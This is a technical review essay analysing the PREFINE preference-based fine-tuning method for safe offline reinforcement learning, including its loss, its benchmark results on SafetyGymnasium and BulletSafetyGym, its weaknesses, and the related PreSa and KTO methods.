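For a state $s$ with a supposedly better action $a^+$ and a supposedly worse action $a^-$, PREFINE uses the same difference of log-ratios as DPO:

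$$\Delta(s,a^+,a^-)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}$$

The loss has one half for the safe trajectories $D_p$ and one for the unsafe trajectories $D_{np}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{p}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+)\sim D_p,\;a^-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+|s)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{np}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^-)\sim D_{np},\;a^+\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

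Training minimises the sum of the two terms. The term with $\lambda$ is the imitation term, which applies only to safe trajectories. After searching over several values, Verma and colleagues set $\lambda=1.6$ and $\beta=0.05$ for the SafetyGymnasium tasks, and $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for the BulletSafetyGym tasks.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend and can either brake or keep its speed. The reference policy brakes with probability 0.2, and the policy in training now brakes with probability 0.4. The state comes from a safe drive in which the driver braked, and the policy happens to sample keeping speed. Then

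$$\Delta=\log\frac{0.4}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.6}{0.8}\approx0.98$$

With the SafetyGymnasium settings, the comparison adds $-\log\sigma(0.049)\approx0.67$ to the loss, and the imitation term adds $-1.6\log0.4\approx1.47$. If the state instead came from an unsafe drive in which the driver kept speed, and the policy sampled braking, the comparison would still add 0.67, but there would be no imitation term. If the policy sampled the logged action, $\Delta$ would be zero and the comparison would not change the policy.

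Each training iteration has four steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories.
2. Sample one action from the current policy at every recorded state in them.
3. Mark the recorded action as better in the safe trajectories and as worse in the unsafe ones.
4. Compute the loss over all the pairs and adjust the policy by one gradient step.

The experiments repeat this 500,000 times, which takes about an hour and a half per task on one graphics processor. Training needs no cost values, fitted cost model or simulator. Since every batch contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories, each of the 20 unsafe ones appears five times as often as each of the 100 safe ones.

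### Why the second action comes from the policy

Verma and colleagues decided against taking both actions from the logs, which would mean pairing the action at a state in a safe drive with the one recorded at its nearest neighbour, the most similar state in an unsafe drive. The states consist of many continuous measurements, so exact matches are often unavailable, and 20 unsafe trajectories offer few candidates. An action that made sense at a different speed or position may also be unrealistic in the safe drive's state.

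*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applies DPO to a system that retrieves documents in several steps. It avoids the search by pairing actions from the same step of a better and a worse episode. But the two actions may then belong to different states, so the constant might not cancel.

Sampling from the policy guarantees that the two actions being compared share a state. It also concentrates training on actions the policy would take, and the samples change as the policy does. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses a similar construction for language models that call software tools. At each step of an expert's record, it samples four actions from the model, discards any that are equivalent to the expert's choice, and keeps the most probable of the rest. If none remains, it skips the step. PREFINE takes a single sample and doesn't filter it.

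Verma and colleagues call the sequence of sampled actions a counterfactual trajectory, but a car could not follow it. If the car had braked at the first state, it would have reached a different second state. Each sampled action is a separate departure from the recorded drive. None of these actions was carried out, so the data contain no costs for them.

### Where the comparisons go wrong

A sampled action may be at least as safe as the recorded one, even when the recorded action comes from a safe trajectory. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some actions within a safe trajectory are unsafe. They only want the assumed order to hold on average, so that the sampled actions have a higher total cost than a safe trajectory and a lower total cost than an unsafe one.

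Early in training, even the average may be wrong for the unsafe set. On HalfCheetah, the reference policy's normalised cost is about 8. The paper reports budgets of 30, 40 and 50, so the policy's total cost is at least 240, while the unsafe trajectories average 222. The policy therefore starts out no safer than the behaviour that training marks as worse. The same calculation gives the same result for Walker2d.

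The comparison at a single step can be wrong at any point in training. Suppose a driver exceeds the budget by speeding on a motorway and later brakes correctly for a pedestrian. PREFINE marks that braking as worse than whatever action the policy samples, including driving on. If the driver overtakes dangerously once on another drive but stays within the budget, PREFINE marks the overtaking as better than waiting. This is the credit assignment problem again, and PREFINE relies on many comparisons to average out the errors.

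According to Verma and colleagues, the imitation term reduces but doesn't eliminate this noise. It can steady a policy that receives contradictory comparisons, but it also makes unsafe actions inside safe trajectories more probable, so it can't correct them.

Language models trained this way face similar problems. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found a substantial amount of toxic text among the answers that people had preferred, so they discarded those answers. Instead, they contrasted labelled harmful answers with the model's own samples, much as PREFINE does for unsafe trajectories. Only making harmful answers less probable would have ruined the model, and the contrast with its own samples prevented this. They also averaged over several samples for each harmful answer, so that one bad sample mattered less, and added moral instructions to the prompts to make the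 early samples less harmful. A driving policy usually can't follow an instruction to drive more carefully, but PREFINE could average over several actions.

### How much of the training is imitation

The chosen weights make PREFINE's safe half much closer to behaviour cloning than it looks from the formula. Chen and Yuille prove that at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, the comparison on average pushes the policy in exactly the same direction as imitation if the worse action is a plain sample from the policy. The comparison has weight $\beta/2$, and the imitation term has weight $\lambda$.

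This is because the sampled actions have no effect on average. A policy samples its probable actions often and its improbable ones rarely, and the resulting pushes cancel out, leaving only the push towards the recorded action. The same argument applies to the unsafe half, which leaves only a push away from the recorded action, also with weight $\beta/2$.

For the SafetyGymnasium tasks, $\beta/2$ is 0.025 and $\lambda$ is 1.6, so at the start PREFINE copies the safe trajectories with a weight of 1.625 and moves away from the unsafe ones with a weight of 0.025. The ratio is 65 to 1 for these tasks and 11 to 1 for the BulletSafetyGym tasks.

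These ratios overstate how much imitation dominates later in training. As the policy comes to match the safe trajectories, imitation changes it less, so the comparisons matter more despite their small weights. Chen and Yuille used an even smaller comparison weight relative to imitation. Adding comparisons still raised their largest model's success rate on simulated customer-service tasks to 41.4 per cent, from 23.8 per cent with imitation on the same augmented data. However, their filter removes samples that match the expert's choice, so each comparison is more likely to involve a real mistake. Cloning the same 100 safe trajectories is therefore an especially important baseline for PREFINE.

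### What a policy learns once it is already safe

At every state from a safe trajectory, PREFINE marks the policy's action as worse than the recorded one, even after the policy has become safe. The safe trajectories on HalfCheetah have an average cost of 23, so PREFINE would push a policy with a cost of 5 towards behaviour with a higher cost.

The safe half rewards similarity to the recorded drivers. Suppose that in one state the safe drivers brake 60 per cent of the time and the policy brakes 40 per cent of the time. Among the pairs that contain both actions, braking is the recorded action, and so counts as better, in

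$$\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4}\approx69\text{ per cent}$$

of cases. Once the policy also brakes 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 50 per cent. Both figures would be the same whether braking prevented a crash or made no difference. In general, if $q(a|s)$ is the safe drivers' probability of an action, these labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the score $\log\frac{q(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}$. The score is high for actions that the safe drivers take more often than the policy does, and cost does not enter it.

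*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for SPIN, which trains a language model to prefer human answers to its own. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, the loss is at its minimum and training stops. In the paper's experiments, the average benchmark score rose by 2.66 percentage points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fixed human data limits how well the model can perform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore classes SPIN as a form of imitation.

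SPIN's proof does not carry over unchanged, because SPIN updates its reference model after every round while PREFINE keeps the original. Once PREFINE's policy matches the safe drivers, the logged action in a pair can't be distinguished from the policy's own. The best prediction is then a probability of one half, which the formula gives for every pair only if the policy equals the reference policy. The comparisons from safe trajectories therefore push the matched policy weakly back towards the reference policy, which speeds, and the imitation term has to counteract this.

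The unsafe half becomes more accurate as the policy improves, because the sampled actions are more often safer than the recorded ones. It is less reliable in dangerous states that occur only in unsafe trajectories, where the policy has no good example to copy and any action it samples counts as better than the recorded one. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and the recorded driver brakes too late. If the policy samples accelerating, that would count as an improvement.

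### The label-mismatch measurement

Verma and colleagues tried to measure how noisy the comparisons are on two tasks by tracking a "label mismatch" percentage over the first 200,000 training steps. They also tracked it for a mixed strategy that uses a nearest neighbour from the data when it finds one and a policy sample otherwise.

| Task | Source of the second action | Mismatch at the start | Mismatch at the end |
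|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Policy | about 70% | about 62% |
| HalfCheetah | Mixed | about 90% | about 75% |
| Walker2d | Policy | about 54% | about 38% |
| Walker2d | Mixed | about 75% | about 60% |

They interpret the lower and falling mismatch rates for policy sampling as a sign of a cleaner training signal. But they define a mismatch as a pair in which the recorded and sampled behaviour have different safety indicators, and PREFINE needs that difference. If both actions are safe or both unsafe, the indicators give no basis for preferring one. Taken literally, the definition means that 70 per cent of the HalfCheetah comparisons contrasted a safe action with an unsafe one at the start and only 62 per cent did later, and that the mixed strategy was better.

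Elsewhere the paper describes the same figures as the percentage of "noisy (false) labels", so a mismatch may instead mean a pair that lacks the order PREFINE assumes. This reading fits the paper's interpretation better. It would also mean that most of the HalfCheetah pairs still lacked that order after 200,000 steps.

Under either definition, the total says little about how safe the policy has become, because it combines the two sets of trajectories. Suppose each recorded action carries its trajectory's label and each set supplies half of the pairs. Let $u_p$ be the share of sampled actions that are unsafe in states from safe trajectories, and $u_{np}$ the share in states from unsafe ones. The indicators then differ in a fraction

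$$\tfrac12\,(u_p+1-u_{np})$$

of the pairs. If 90 per cent of the policy's actions are unsafe in both kinds of state, the fraction is 50 per cent. If only 10 per cent are unsafe in both, it is also 50 per cent. As a policy becomes safer, its comparisons with unsafe trajectories improve and its comparisons with safe trajectories get worse, and the total hides both changes.

The figures do show that the two sampling strategies produce different mixtures of pairs. The paper's separate remark that the mixed strategy led to higher costs is better support for policy sampling. To test the comparisons directly, one could reset the simulator to a recorded state, try both actions, let the policy continue from each, and compare the total costs. Separate results for the safe and unsafe trajectories would show where the assumed order holds. Verma and colleagues do not explain how they obtained safety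 indicators for actions that were never taken.

### RPO's assumptions in control

The PREFINE paper describes its loss as "functionally identical" to RPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\eta\beta$. The formulas have the same form, but PREFINE's settings correspond to an $\eta$ of 32 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for BulletSafetyGym, whereas Liu and colleagues used 0.005 in their RPO experiments. RPO's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data that PREFINE's comparisons mostly don't meet.

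RPO's theorem applies to a fixed set of independent comparisons. In PREFINE, one action in each pair comes from the policy and changes at every training step, so training does not minimise one fixed loss. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) names unstable optimisation as a major limitation of SPIN, which also trains on the model's own changing samples. PREFINE's comparisons also aren't independent, because all those from one drive share its label. The 120 trajectories therefore supply only 120 labels, however many states they contain.

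The theorem also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with one true reward. PREFINE has no judge, and the same two actions in the same state get opposite labels depending on whether the recorded action came from a safe or an unsafe trajectory. The labels from safe trajectories fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but with a score that changes whenever the policy changes. In general, no score fits the labels from safe and unsafe trajectories together. This matters because Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not come from a reward, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from data that cover only such a policy, however many comparisons it has.

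In control, the distribution of contexts is not fixed, because the policy's actions affect which states it reaches. If the new policy reaches a state that never appears in the logs, RPO's bound for a new mix of prompts is useless, because that state has become more common by an infinite factor.

PREFINE's construction has an advantage in coverage, but only in recorded states. In the three-response example, PREFINE would sample the unrecorded bad response $c$ once the policy gave it much probability. If the state came from a safe trajectory, PREFINE would then mark $c$ as worse than the recorded action.

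Coverage of the states is less certain. Verma and colleagues report that the states in the safe and unsafe trajectories overlap by about 70 per cent, measured as the shared part divided by everything that either set covers. This overlap helps the two halves of the loss to correct each other, but it does not show whether either set contains the states that the new policy will visit. The measurement also uses a simplified map of the states, in which two states can look close even if they differ in ways that matter for control. Chen and Yuille acknowledge the same gap in their method, which cannot train on new states that the model's behaviour would lead to.

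The theory carries over only at individual recorded states, where the constant in DPO's formula cancels exactly and the result about the first training steps holds. RPO's bound on how far a policy falls short of a better one does not carry over, so it supports an expectation of safe driving only by analogy. Verma and colleagues note that RPO's theory was developed for language models with one-step feedback. They adopt its structure and rely on experiments to show that it helps in control.

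## PREFINE's benchmark results and what they show

PREFINE has no guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from trials in simulators. Verma and colleagues tested it on 12 of the 38 DSRL tasks, citing limited computing power. In five SafetyGymnasium tasks, simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d) have to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot steers around hazards to reach a target. The other five tasks come from BulletSafetyGym, where a ball, car or drone runs or circles. None of the 12 comes from the driving simulator MetaDrive, although driving is the paper's main example.

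For each task, Verma and colleagues set cost budgets of 30, 40 and 50, drew five different samples of training trajectories at each budget, and used five random seeds. That makes 75 trained policies per task if they combined every choice with every other. Each evaluation ran a policy for 100 episodes. They compared PREFINE with four methods:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the 100 safe trajectories that PREFINE receives and ignores the 20 unsafe ones.
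- Preference-based policy learning (PPL) starts from the reference policy and learns from Bradley-Terry comparisons, with no imitation term.
- SafeDICE learns from a few labelled unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled mixture: Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, estimate which behaviour in the mixture is unsafe, discount it and clone the rest.
- Constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) estimates the later reward and cost of each action: Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat any action unlike the recorded ones as unsafe.

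CPQ requires a numerical reward and cost at every step, while PREFINE requires only labels showing which trajectories are safe. SafeDICE uses labelled unsafe trajectories but has no labelled safe ones.

### Cost and reward after fine-tuning

PREFINE had two aims, to bring cost within budget and to keep the reference policy's reward. It came much closer to the first.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
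|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93 | 0.75 | 9.81 | 0.03 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Mean of all 12 tasks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

Normalised cost fell below 1 on every task except CarCircle. This figure is an average over three budgets, so it can hide a failure at the strictest one. On six of the tasks, however, it is below a third, so average cost was within all three budgets. Verma and colleagues also say that PREFINE reduces "catastrophic failures", but average costs cannot show this. Reporting the share of the 100 evaluation episodes that went over budget would test the claim directly and need no further training.

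On the speed-limit tasks, PREFINE was safer than the trajectories it learned from. Its normalised cost of 0.13 on AntVelocity corresponds to a total cost of between 4 and 7 at the stated budgets, while the safe trajectories averaged 26. PREFINE was also safer than its data on the other four robots. The preference comparisons may explain this, but imitation alone can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues, who built DSRL, deliberately kept some randomness in the policies that collected the data, and a learned policy may act more steadily. When they cloned all the safe Walker2d trajectories, with no comparisons, the policy reached a cost of 0.04 and a reward of 0.79.

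The reward results do not support the claim that PREFINE retains "expert-level task performance". Mean reward fell by about a quarter. Normalised reward did not fall on AntVelocity and fell only slightly on CarRun (0.99 to 0.93), but it fell by between 19 and 57 per cent on eight of the 12 tasks.

Some of this loss was probably unavoidable on tasks such as BallRun, where the safe trajectories earn much less than the unsafe ones. But on HalfCheetah, the two sets earn about the same, and PREFINE's reward still fell from 0.99 to 0.86. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a Constrained Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded rewards and costs, scored 1.00 on HalfCheetah at a cost of 0.01. It also stayed within tighter budgets on CarCircle, with a reward of 0.75, so that task is possible even though PREFINE failed at it.

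PREFINE often left most of its cost budget unused. On Walker2d, it incurred a total cost of about 1 when at least 30 was allowed. The budget affects training only by determining which trajectories count as safe. It does not appear in the loss, so training gives the policy no signal that it could go faster.

Imitation may also hold the reward down. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy that copies how often safe demonstrators take each action also copies their weaker performance. Their method instead imitates a faster, less careful expert while allowing only actions within the range of the safe demonstrations. Comparing PREFINE's reward with the normalised reward of the 100 safe trajectories could show whether the data or the method is the limit. If PREFINE's policy earns less than those trajectories, training has lost reward that they achieved.

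### How PREFINE compares with the baselines

These averages, calculated from the paper's results, cover all 12 tasks:

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| BC | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| PPL | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE has the best averages of the trained methods, and on nine tasks it earned the most reward of any policy within budget. But its advantage over behavior cloning (BC) comes entirely from SafetyGymnasium. On the five BulletSafetyGym tasks, BC averaged a reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.59, while PREFINE averaged 0.63 and 0.56. Each stayed within budget on four of the five. The preference comparisons and the 20 unsafe trajectories made almost no difference to the averages on these tasks.

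On SafetyGymnasium, the BC scores look suspiciously poor. The Walker2d clone had a normalised cost of 3.21, or a total cost of at least 96, after learning from trajectories whose cost averaged 10. Accumulated small errors could explain this, and 100 trajectories may be too few for plain cloning. But on Swimmer, BC's reward of 0.52 and cost of 4.83 are close to the 0.49 and 4.72 that Liu and colleagues got by cloning all the data, safe and unsafe. The baseline may therefore have learned from unsafe trajectories too.

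Verma and colleagues built PREFINE's policy as a variational autoencoder, a network that can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. They say they matched network architectures when they timed the methods, but if BC used a simpler network in the main tests, some of PREFINE's lead could also come from the network.

Running PREFINE with $\beta$ set to zero would settle most of this. Every comparison would then add the same constant to the loss, so only imitation would affect the policy. The starting point, network, data and number of steps would stay the same. This is the most important missing experiment because the imitation term has 64 times the weight of the comparisons at the start of training on SafetyGymnasium. If this version matched PREFINE, the preference part of the method would be unnecessary on these tasks.

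The CPQ baseline's results also differ from earlier ones. On the five BulletSafetyGym tasks, CPQ averaged a reward of 0.08 and a cost of 0.18, compared with 0.57 and 1.53 in Liu and colleagues' tests. On CarCircle, Liu and colleagues' version had a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.33, better than any policy that stayed within budget in the PREFINE paper. Verma and colleagues say that all methods used the same dataset splits in the timing tests. If CPQ also had only 120 trajectories in the main tests, the small sample could explain the difference, since CPQ has to estimate long-term rewards and costs. Running CPQ on the full datasets at the same budgets would show how much the sample size matters.

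SafeDICE did better than the paper's text suggests. Verma and colleagues write that it was safe on 83 per cent of SafetyGymnasium tasks and 60 per cent of BulletSafetyGym tasks, but by their own scores it stayed within budget on six of seven and four of five. The data may also suit SafeDICE badly. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) note that it assumes each unlabelled trajectory has either low or high cost, while many in DSRL fall in between. They add that preference methods such as PPL have difficulty when they treat an unlabelled mixture as safe.

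It is also unclear how PPL worked. Jang and colleagues' version fits a reward model and then uses weighted behavior cloning. Verma and colleagues describe theirs as direct preference learning in one place and as learning an explicit reward model in another. If theirs learned directly from preferences, it is close to PREFINE without the imitation term, and its low reward is further evidence that this term matters.

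The paper does not define the ± figures on its scores, and some are surprisingly small. BC's average normalised cost on HalfCheetah is 4.10 ± 0.04. A policy with a constant total cost of 157 would have the same average, but its normalised cost would be 5.2 at a budget of 30 and 3.1 at a budget of 50. The ± figure therefore probably leaves out the differences between budgets. Separate results for each budget and each sample of trajectories would show how much the scores vary.

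### The imitation term and its weight

Removing the imitation term reduced cost further but badly damaged performance. Verma and colleagues write that return "collapses below 88%" within the first 10,000 training steps, which could mean that the policy kept 88 per cent of its return or lost that much. They found the same pattern on Hopper. The test shows that the imitation term protects reward, but the lower cost is harder to interpret because a robot that can no longer run will also stay under a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, for instance, PPL had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of only 0.28.

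PREFINE also varies the two weights on Walker2d, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0 and $\beta$ to 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95, using three seeds. Less imitation reduced both the average cost and the cost of the worst episodes, but also reduced reward, most clearly when $\beta$ was large. This is some evidence that the comparisons make the policy safer.

In DPO's theory, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but when $\lambda$ is fixed, it also gives the comparisons more influence relative to imitation. PREFINE worked best with a high $\lambda$ and a low $\beta$, which means imitation outweighed the comparisons.

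Verma and colleagues say they chose both weights using a validation set, but they do not describe it. They might have used held-out trajectories, or they might have run candidate policies in the simulator, in which case only the training was offline. They also tried several dataset sizes and kept the smallest that gave consistently good results, which was 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. A company that tuned a driving policy this way would have to test the candidates on the road.

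The baselines kept the settings from their original publications, which gives PREFINE a further advantage. Jang and colleagues designed SafeDICE to work without a search over settings, because testing settings in the real world is costly and risky. A fairer test would tune every method for the same number of runs on some tasks, then fix the settings and compare the methods on the rest.

### Dataset size, budgets and running time

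PREFINE's results were stable when Verma and colleagues changed the number of safe or unsafe trajectories on AntVelocity and Walker2d. However, the safe trajectories on these tasks earn roughly as much reward as the unsafe ones, so a policy can do well by copying a few good examples. BallRun would be a harder test. Training with no unsafe trajectories would show whether the half of the loss that uses them contributes anything.

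DSRL already includes a filter that makes the task harder by removing high-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range, so the remaining low-cost examples earn low rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training on data filtered this way usually produced policies with high reward and high cost on BulletSafetyGym. Running PREFINE on the filtered data would test whether it can keep the reference policy's speed when none of the safe demonstrations are fast.

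Raising the budget from 30 to 50 barely changed reward and slightly increased cost. This range is narrow, and the safe SafetyGymnasium trajectories have average costs between 9 and 26, so many of them would count as safe at every budget tested. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses a budget of 10 for this suite. PREFINE's Swimmer policy has a total cost between 11 and 18, which exceeds that budget. A lower budget would also change the training data, so only retraining would show whether PREFINE can meet it.

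Fine-tuning with PREFINE took about 1.5 hours on Walker2d, compared with more than 10 hours for SafeDICE and CPQ. Verma and colleagues report using the same hardware and number of training iterations for all methods, though they name the GPU as an A100 in one place and a V100 in another. The 1.5 hours do not include training the reference policy. Leaving out that time is reasonable for a company that already has a trained policy, but SafeDICE and CPQ train from scratch.

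Verma and colleagues attribute PREFINE's speed to avoiding both nested optimisation and distribution matching. Nested optimisation cannot explain why SafeDICE is slow, since Jang and colleagues reduce its main problem to a single minimisation. A more useful comparison would time every method from the start until it first meets the budget, including the time spent training the reference policy. It should also include BC, which is simpler than PREFINE and did about as well on BulletSafetyGym.

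### Inconsistent budgets and the CarRun data

The stated budgets of 30, 40 and 50 do not fit the BulletSafetyGym scores. The BallRun reference policy has a normalised cost of 3.88, which at these budgets means a total cost of at least 116. But the highest total cost of any BallRun trajectory in DSRL is 80, and the policy was cloned from trajectories in that dataset. The other four tasks in the suite have the same problem. With Liu and colleagues' budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the BallRun total would be about 67, and all five reference policies would fall within the range of costs recorded in DSRL. Verma and colleagues may have used those budgets here.

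PREFINE's appendix lists yet another set of budgets for these tasks, including 80 for BallRun and 40 for CarRun. These equal the highest costs recorded in DSRL, so almost no trajectory would count as unsafe. Without the correct budgets, readers cannot tell from the scores how strict a limit the policies met. Publishing the unnormalised total costs would fix this.

Another problem is that CarRun's safe and unsafe trajectories have the same mean cost, 34.84. The two sets have different average rewards, 531 and 505, so they do not contain the same trajectories. With a budget of 30, the safe set's mean cost could not exceed 30. With a budget of 50, there would be no unsafe set, because no recorded trajectory has a cost above 40. The error matters because CarRun is one of only two tasks on which PREFINE kept almost all its reward. Verma and colleagues say they released the sampling code, so other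 researchers could rebuild both sets, check their costs and repeat the training.

### Missing comparisons and clean labels

The paper does not compare PREFINE with Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which uses only recorded actions. If CPL were given the same trajectories, reference policy and imitation term as PREFINE, any difference in the results would come from how each method builds its preference comparisons. PreSa, from Gong and colleagues, is another natural baseline.

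Verma and colleagues exclude SafeDPO, saying it depends on explicit costs. But SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, requires only preferences and yes-or-no safety labels, so one could apply its label-based margin to PREFINE's pairs. Verma and colleagues also leave out TraC, an earlier offline method from Gong's group, because it makes different assumptions about the data. Seo and colleagues handled a similar mismatch by estimating rewards and costs from the demonstrations and giving these estimates to TraC and other methods that need them.

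Cloning every safe trajectory is the simplest missing baseline. It would have needed no extra information, even though PREFINE uses only 120 labeled trajectories. Verma and colleagues selected those 120 by dividing each full dataset at the cost budget and then ranking trajectories by reward or cost, which already required a safety label for every trajectory.

This selection also made the labels unusually clear. On HalfCheetah, the average cost of the unsafe trajectories was nearly ten times that of the safe ones, a difference a human judge would probably notice. Real logs contain many borderline drives and may have no recorded cost to sort them by. To test the method for its intended use, people would have to label an ordinary sample of trajectories without seeing the costs.

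An easier test would add errors to the existing labels. DSRL includes a filter that relabels 1, 5 or 10 per cent of high-cost trajectories as safe and highly rewarding, and some methods, including CPQ, did much worse on data altered this way. If five of PREFINE's 100 safe trajectories were dangerous, the imitation term would train the policy to copy them.

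## Learning from safety labels on trajectory segments

PREFINE applies the label on a whole drive to every action in it, so many of its comparisons are wrong. PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), by Gong and colleagues, applies each label to the whole segment of driving that a judge saw. It trains the policy to give safe segments a higher total score than unsafe ones, and it also learns from reward preferences. The safety part adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a language-model method that needs no pairs, only answers individually labeled good or bad, much as a recorded drive is labeled safe or unsafe.

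### How KTO learns from single answers

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain matters less to them, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

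In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio $r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, which shows how much more probable training has made an answer. The loss for one answer is

$$\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]\ \text{ if it is good},\qquad \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]\ \text{ if it is bad}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the policy. A good answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above this average. Sampling new answers is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate $z_0$ by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt. They set negative estimates to zero.

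The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ allow gains and losses to count differently and correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when the good examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, this means giving each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

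On the GSM8K mathematics test, a Zephyr model scored 53.5 per cent after KTO and 40.0 after DPO on the same data. Without the reference point, KTO scored 49.5. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the good examples. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

An answer far from the reference point in either direction has almost no effect on KTO's training, which matters for safety. With $\beta=1$, the factor that scales the update is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.007 for a bad answer 5 above it. A logarithmic loss like DPO's would give that answer a factor of 0.99. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because an example that conflicts strongly with the policy may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore difficult but correct examples.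 In driving, such an example might show a reckless habit that training has accidentally strengthened.

### PreSa's segment score

PreSa replaces the answer with a segment $\tau$ and adds up the log-ratios of its actions:

$$\psi(\tau)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\big],\qquad u(\tau)=\psi(\tau)-z_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the average score of the logged segments. With a label $y$ of +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, the safety loss is

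$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,\big(1-\sigma(y\,u(\tau))\big)\big]$$

The term $\sigma(y\,u(\tau))$ acts as the probability of the correct label, so the policy also serves as a classifier of other drivers' segments. The weight $w$ depends on the label. Gong and colleagues gave the unsafe segments ten times the total weight of the safe ones in BulletSafetyGym, but gave the safe segments twice the total weight of the unsafe ones in SafetyGymnasium.

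The policies in the experiments output a single action for each state. The log-probability of a recorded action is the negative of its squared distance from that output, so actions closer to the output count as more probable.

Suppose a lane runs beside a barrier on the right, and steering ranges from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left). In a safe segment of 64 steps, the driver steers 0.1 to the left at every step. In an unsafe one, the driver steers 0.1 to the right. The reference policy steers straight ahead, and the policy in training now copies the safe driver exactly. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, as in BulletSafetyGym, the scores are

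$$\psi_{\text{safe}}=64\,(0.1^2-0^2)=0.64,\qquad \psi_{\text{unsafe}}=64\,(0.1^2-0.2^2)=-1.92$$

If the logs contain equal numbers of these segments, the reference point is −0.64. The safe segment is then 1.28 above it and the unsafe one 1.28 below, so the policy assigns each correct label a probability of 0.78.

### Joining safety to reward preferences

The full method minimises CPL's preference loss on the reward comparisons, subject to a condition on the safety labels:

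$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(y\,u(\tau))\big]\ge\delta$$

Gong and colleagues first describe an acceptable policy as one that gives every segment's correct label a probability of at least $\delta$. The problem they solve requires this only on average, so a policy can misclassify some segments badly and still qualify. They set $\delta$ to 0.95 for BulletSafetyGym and 0.9 for SafetyGymnasium. A Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ turns the condition into a penalty:

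$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu\ge0}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}+\nu\,\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y\,u(\tau))]\big)$$

PreSa also applies the weights $w$ inside the penalty during training. Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier using the cost of new answers, while PreSa adjusts its multiplier using only how well the policy classifies the recorded segments. This keeps training offline, but the multiplier therefore does not depend on the policy's own cost.

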